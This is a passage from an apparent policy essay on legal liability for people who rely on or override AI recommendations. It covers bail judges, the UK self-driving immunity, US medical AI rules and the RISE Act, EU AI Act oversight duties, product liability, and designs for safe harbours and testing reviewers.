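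The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a supervisor who monitored only the number of overrides could not have told them apart. Their years of experience were also similar, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also overreacted to individual cases. After hearing one in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain unrelated low-risk defendants.

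That last finding links poor overrides to fear of blame, though a vivid case could also distort a judge's sense of the risk. Either way, more pressure on these judges would probably not have improved their decisions. If legislators had made overriding safer, judges would also have overridden when they were less sure, and those extra overrides would probably have been worse than the ones they were already making.

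The result may not carry over to every kind of software. Bail judges predict behaviour months ahead from a few minutes' information, and statistics usually beat intuition at that task. The San Francisco sergeant could have read the number plate directly, which was a far better source than the plate reader. Overriding software after that kind of check is very different from overriding it on a hunch about a defendant, even if the deployer records both as a rejected recommendation.

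More informative displays have a similar weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, they raised deference without improving people's judgment of the advice. Incentives and displays seem better at changing how much people defer than at helping them see which recommendations deserve deference. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the few relevant facts that the algorithm lacks, and restricting the discretion of those who still do badly. But to identify those judges, a court needs many comparable cases, near-random assignment and known outcomes, none of which are available to a police force with three detectives and a face recognition program.

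## Laws that grant or refuse the excuse in advance

Courts decide whether an operator's reliance was reasonable only after someone has been hurt, but legislators can settle the question in advance. Britain has enacted an immunity for people in self-driving cars, while American states generally hold clinicians responsible for how they use AI. The European Union regulates how employers and developers organise oversight, but mostly leaves national law to decide whether the overseer must pay damages.

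### Britain's user-in-charge

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024), the "user-in-charge" of an authorised self-driving car will not be criminally liable for how the car drives itself. The user-in-charge is a person who is in the car and able to take control, but is not controlling it, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. If the car runs a red light, the user-in-charge commits no offence. If the car enters a junction too fast and a collision follows after the user takes over, they keep the immunity unless their own driving after taking over fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

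The immunity was not yet in force on 12 June 2026, the date to which the official text is current. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

The most important exception to the user's immunity concerns handovers. A car may issue a "transition demand", which tells the user to take control by the end of a set period, and the immunity normally ends when that period does. The user must be able to perceive the demand and have enough time to respond. The car must also deal safely with a user who fails to respond, and if its failure to do so causes an offence, the user is still immune.

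The immunity also doesn't cover someone who leaves the car badly parked, fails to pay a toll or tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it isn't authorised. Because it covers only the manner of driving, a drunk user-in-charge can still be prosecuted. It is a separate offence to use a car that is in a dangerous state if the danger would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the self-driving feature was engaged. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The test of obviousness is similar to the manifest-error limit proposed earlier for soldiers, but it applies when the person has time to look.

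Defendants must prove that they were the user-in-charge and, normally, that the transition period had not ended. Much of the evidence will presumably be in data held by the company behind the car, so the immunity will be more useful if defendants can get that data. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), the government had sought views on data collection but had not published its response by late July 2026.

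The company responsible for the car's driving is the "authorised self-driving entity". If the car does something that would be an offence if a human were driving, the government can fine the company, order it to prevent a recurrence or suspend the car's authorisation. It can also order the company to compensate other road users, who can then recover the money as a debt. Crash victims can also seek compensation from insurers, whose role a 2018 Act confirmed, as Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains. The user is immune only from criminal liability, so the immunity doesn't prevent victims from being compensated.

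A car counts as travelling autonomously under the Act only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job at Uber was to monitor in this way, would not have qualified for the excuse. Parliament has said that some machines must be safe enough to need no supervision and that their users should not be punished for failing to supervise them, but it has not excused people who supervise a machine badly.

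That makes the Act a weak precedent for excusing doctors and detectives, who are supposed to judge the software's output. Drivers who use only driver assistance also remain responsible, though some may wrongly think they are immune. Simmons & Simmons report that from 7 January 2027 companies may not use terms such as "self-driving" to market a vehicle to British users unless it is officially listed or authorised as able to drive itself.

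### American rules for professionals

Under several American rules, following a software recommendation does not by itself excuse a clinician. A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, lets health practitioners use AI for diagnosis and treatment recommendations if they review the records it creates. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline doctors, advised in 2024 that physicians are responsible for how they respond to AI. It said that a physician who follows a recommendation should be able to give a rationale, and that one who departs from it should document why. The guidance doesn't bind the boards. It could also discourage some good overrides, because it calls for a written explanation only when the physician overrides the software.

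California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A California doctor could therefore still show that relying on an AI's output was reasonable because a competent colleague would have trusted it too.

The U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), known as the RISE Act, is a bill that would protect developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no co-sponsors and no action after its introduction, and PolicySoup's bill tracker page, *RISE Act of 2025*, shows it still in committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass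 it first.

The bill would make developers immune from civil suits over errors their AI makes when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Publish a model card, which describes the system's training data, performance and limitations.
2. Publish the model specification, meaning the instructions that shape the system's behaviour, with redactions only for trade secrets unrelated to safety.
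3. Give professionals clear documentation of known limitations, failure modes and appropriate uses.

The developer would have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a serious new failure. A developer who missed the deadline would lose the immunity only if the omission caused later harm. The immunity would not cover fraud or reckless or wilful misconduct.

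*Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), from the Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, describes the bill as clarifying that professionals keep a legal duty to verify AI outputs, but no operative provision creates or restates that duty. The bill's findings mention professionals' obligation to understand their tools, and its definition of a learned professional includes independent judgment. The bill would mainly remove one defendant from potential lawsuits.

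In the earlier example, a doctor who reasonably trusts a dosing program after a faulty update has committed no breach. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had met the conditions and wasn't reckless would be immune, so the patient would have to prove that the hospital was at fault. If the hospital had adapted the program, it might also claim the immunity, because anyone who modifies an AI product counts as a developer.

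The disclosure conditions would still help doctors judge a program's competence, by showing where it fails, and help hospitals compare products before buying one. Disclosure would also make some reliance harder to excuse, since a doctor who ignored a published warning about patients like hers could hardly claim there were no warning signs. However, a long technical document helps a doctor only if someone gives her time to read it or a usable summary.

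The bill would do little for people harmed by police or military software. Developers of face recognition would normally get no immunity under it, because a suspect is not a detective's client, so they would have no new reason to publish their error rates.

### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers and employers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on organisations. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

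The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Authority matters because a nurse who notices an error but needs a manager's permission to act on it can't really oversee the system. Article 26 doesn't set a minimum time per case. A regulator could treat adequate time as part of the necessary support, but a deployer might dispute that.

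A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate. The second check, like a photo line-up after a face match, would be more useful if it used other evidence.

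These duties were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

| High-risk system | When the oversight duties start |
|---|---|
| New systems for listed uses, including many in policing and the courts | 2 December 2027 |
| New AI in regulated products, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
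| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

"Older" means on the market or in service before the relevant start date. A private clinic could use an old diagnostic program indefinitely without these duties applying, as long as the program's design doesn't change significantly. This may give deployers a reason to keep older software longer.

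The omnibus also softened employers' general duty to make staff competent with AI. Employers must now take measures to support AI literacy, but needn't guarantee any particular level. Once Article 26 takes effect, its stronger requirement will still apply to people who oversee high-risk systems.

The delay was partly due to late technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on developers' quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the omnibus only postponed them. Supporters of stronger oversight could also object to the delay, but for the opposite reason.

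Even when these duties apply, they don't determine whether a court should excuse a particular operator. Regulators can fine a deployer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover for breaching Article 26, but the fine doesn't go to the injured person, and each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. The duties could still influence lawsuits. For example, an operator who had received no training could cite Article 26 as evidence of what the employer should have provided. Good training, enough time and clear authority would make it harder for an operator to blame working conditions.

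### Who pays under European liability law

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products regardless of fault, and it expressly covers software, including AI, as Inside Privacy explains. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so and another twelve countries had draft legislation. The directive covers products put into circulation after 8 December 2026, so many programs already in use will stay under the old rules.

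An injured person must still prove a defect, harm and a causal link between them. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes new help for claimants, including access to evidence and presumptions of defect or causation that the manufacturer can rebut. That could help patients who know that a program gave bad advice but can't explain why. A wrong output doesn't prove a defect by itself, because the test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and they aren't entitled to expect a cancer detector to catch every cancer.

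If a defect and a doctor's careless check both contributed to an injury, the directive also prevents the developer from using the doctor's carelessness to reduce what it owes the patient. The developer may still be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law. This partly counters the moral crumple zone, though the rule governs compensation and won't stop newspapers or employers from blaming the doctor.

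The directive doesn't make a hospital liable merely for using the software, so national negligence law still governs claims over poor training or rushed staff. The directive also covers injury and damage to property, but not loss of liberty in itself. Someone who spends a week in jail after a false facial recognition match may have no claim under it unless they suffered a recognised psychological injury as a result.

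The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. Its withdrawal leaves those questions to each country's law.

The proposed directive would have had limited effect for the operators discussed here, because its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system had only given advice that a person took into account before acting. The recitals reasoned that the harm in such cases could be traced to a human decision in the ordinary way. That is doubtful when a radiologist has 40 seconds to review a screen full of flags. Her patient may find it very difficult to prove what she would have decided without the flags, and the directive would not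 have made this easier.

### Four possible designs

None of these laws was designed to make doctors or detectives check algorithmic guidance as well as possible. Legislators with that aim would have to consider how a rule affects when operators override the guidance, how carefully they check it, what compensation injured people receive, and what reason deployers have to give staff enough time and training.

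| Design | Override threshold | Checking effort | Compensation | Deployer's incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Undistorted if it covers both mistakes, far too high if it covers only deference | Low | Depends on an insurer or employer | Weak unless it is separately liable |
| Sole operator responsibility | Depends which mistake courts punish more | High if she can check and can pay | Limited by her insurance and savings | Weak |
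| Safe harbour for documented checking | Undistorted if it also covers overrides | As high as the conditions require | Uncertain when a proper check misses the error | Strong only if the employer stays liable |
| Deployer liability, operator indemnified | Set largely by workplace discipline | Depends on supervision and conscience | Most reliable | Strong if injured people sue |

Full immunity is easiest to defend when lawmakers don't want the person to check, as with Britain's self-driving cars. In a hospital, it would give doctors one less reason to look for errors. Patients could also lose their claim against the hospital if it inherited the doctor's immunity. Judging by the earlier numerical model, immunity that protected doctors only when they followed the software would be even worse.

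Making the operator solely responsible is simple, and it puts pressure on the person best placed to catch an error in the individual case. But operators rarely decide how many cases they must review in an hour. If neither the hospital nor the developer can be sued, both can save money at the operator's expense, and the patient can recover no more than the operator or her insurer can pay. The American rules do not go this far, since even the RISE Act would still allow claims against the hospital.

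A safe harbour would protect an operator who made a specified check, recorded the result and acted reasonably on it. A radiologist, for example, might have to record her own opinion before seeing the software's. The law should protect her whether she then follows the software or overrides it. It should also adapt the five conditions for reasonable reliance, so that completing a form doesn't protect someone who ignored an obvious warning sign.

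If a patient is injured even though the operator did everything required, she has committed no breach, so the hospital is normally not vicariously liable either. Legislators could avoid this by making the protection personal to the operator and keeping the hospital liable. Otherwise, hospitals would have an incentive to produce records that satisfy the safe harbour but little incentive to find the remaining errors. Hospitals also shouldn't be free to set conditions that their staff have no time to meet.

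Under deployer liability with indemnity, the injured person claims against the deployer, which pays for the operator's mistakes and can recover the money from the operator only if she acted recklessly or deliberately. England's National Health Service already works much like this, since hospital trusts normally pay for their staff's clinical negligence. American cities would need a new statute, because *Monell* rules out vicarious liability in civil rights suits.

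An indemnified operator still has her conscience and career to consider. Her threshold for overriding will depend partly on what her manager punishes, and liability gives the employer a reason to set the right incentives. It may still fail to do so, because a manager might notice every override that slows the queue but almost none of the errors that staff let through. Prosecutors and licensing boards could also still act against a driver who watched television instead of the road.

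The deployer's incentive to give staff time to check the software depends on how often injured people get compensation. Suppose a hospital's software makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases a year, and each error that doctors miss does £20,000 of harm. Doctors catch 40 errors if they have three minutes per case and 70 if they have five. The extra time comes to about 333 hours, which costs £33,300 at £100 an hour and prevents £600,000 of harm. A hospital that paid for all the harm would provide the time. But if only one injured patient in 20 got compensation, the extra time would save the hospital £30,000, and it would be slightly better off keeping the three-minute limit.

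These figures are invented, but in practice many injured people never learn that software contributed to their injury. Direct duties such as those in Article 26 could help, since a regulator can act on an impossible workload without waiting for a patient to sue.

Legislators would also have to decide whether the deployer pays only when an operator was careless or whenever wrong guidance causes harm. If the law requires carelessness, the patient harmed by the faulty dosing program still gets nothing from the hospital unless the hospital itself was at fault. If the law doesn't require it, hospitals that use software face wider liability than hospitals that don't, and some may reject programs that would save lives. As a compromise, the hospital could pay the patient first and then recover the money from the developer when the product was defective. That would work better for a large hospital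 with a good contract than for a small clinic.

### Whether documentation becomes a substitute for checking

The usual objection to a safe harbour is that it would produce paperwork instead of scrutiny. A note that reads "output reviewed, agree" takes a few seconds to write and is almost no evidence that anyone checked the output. The software could also draft the operator's reasons for agreeing with it. In the hospital above, a one-minute note on every case would use half of the extra two minutes.

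This is a good argument against requiring a written justification for everything. Uber's unwatched recordings of its test drivers show the same weakness. But the objection is weaker against records that are hard to produce without doing the work. If the doctor enters a provisional diagnosis before the software shows its own, the timestamp is evidence that she formed a view independently. She only has to explain herself when the two diagnoses differ. If they differ in 8 percent of cases, she and her colleagues write 800 notes a year instead of 10,000. They would have to explain their final decision whether they kept their diagnosis or changed it, so that changing it was no easier than keeping it.

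A doctor could still enter a careless provisional answer, so the hospital should also test whether its staff catch errors. Airport security does this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine. A hospital could similarly plant wrong recommendations and intercept them before they affected a patient. A doctor who catches 60 percent of errors would miss five planted ones in a row only about 1 percent of the time, so a few tests can expose someone who approves recommendations without checking them.

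Staff may learn to recognise the planted test cases, and a police force that runs ten face searches a year can't learn much from testing its own officers. A regulator or the developer could instead test officers from many small forces on the same set of searches. Where most people fail, the deployer should change the job or stop relying on human review, because disciplining individuals won't make the task easier.
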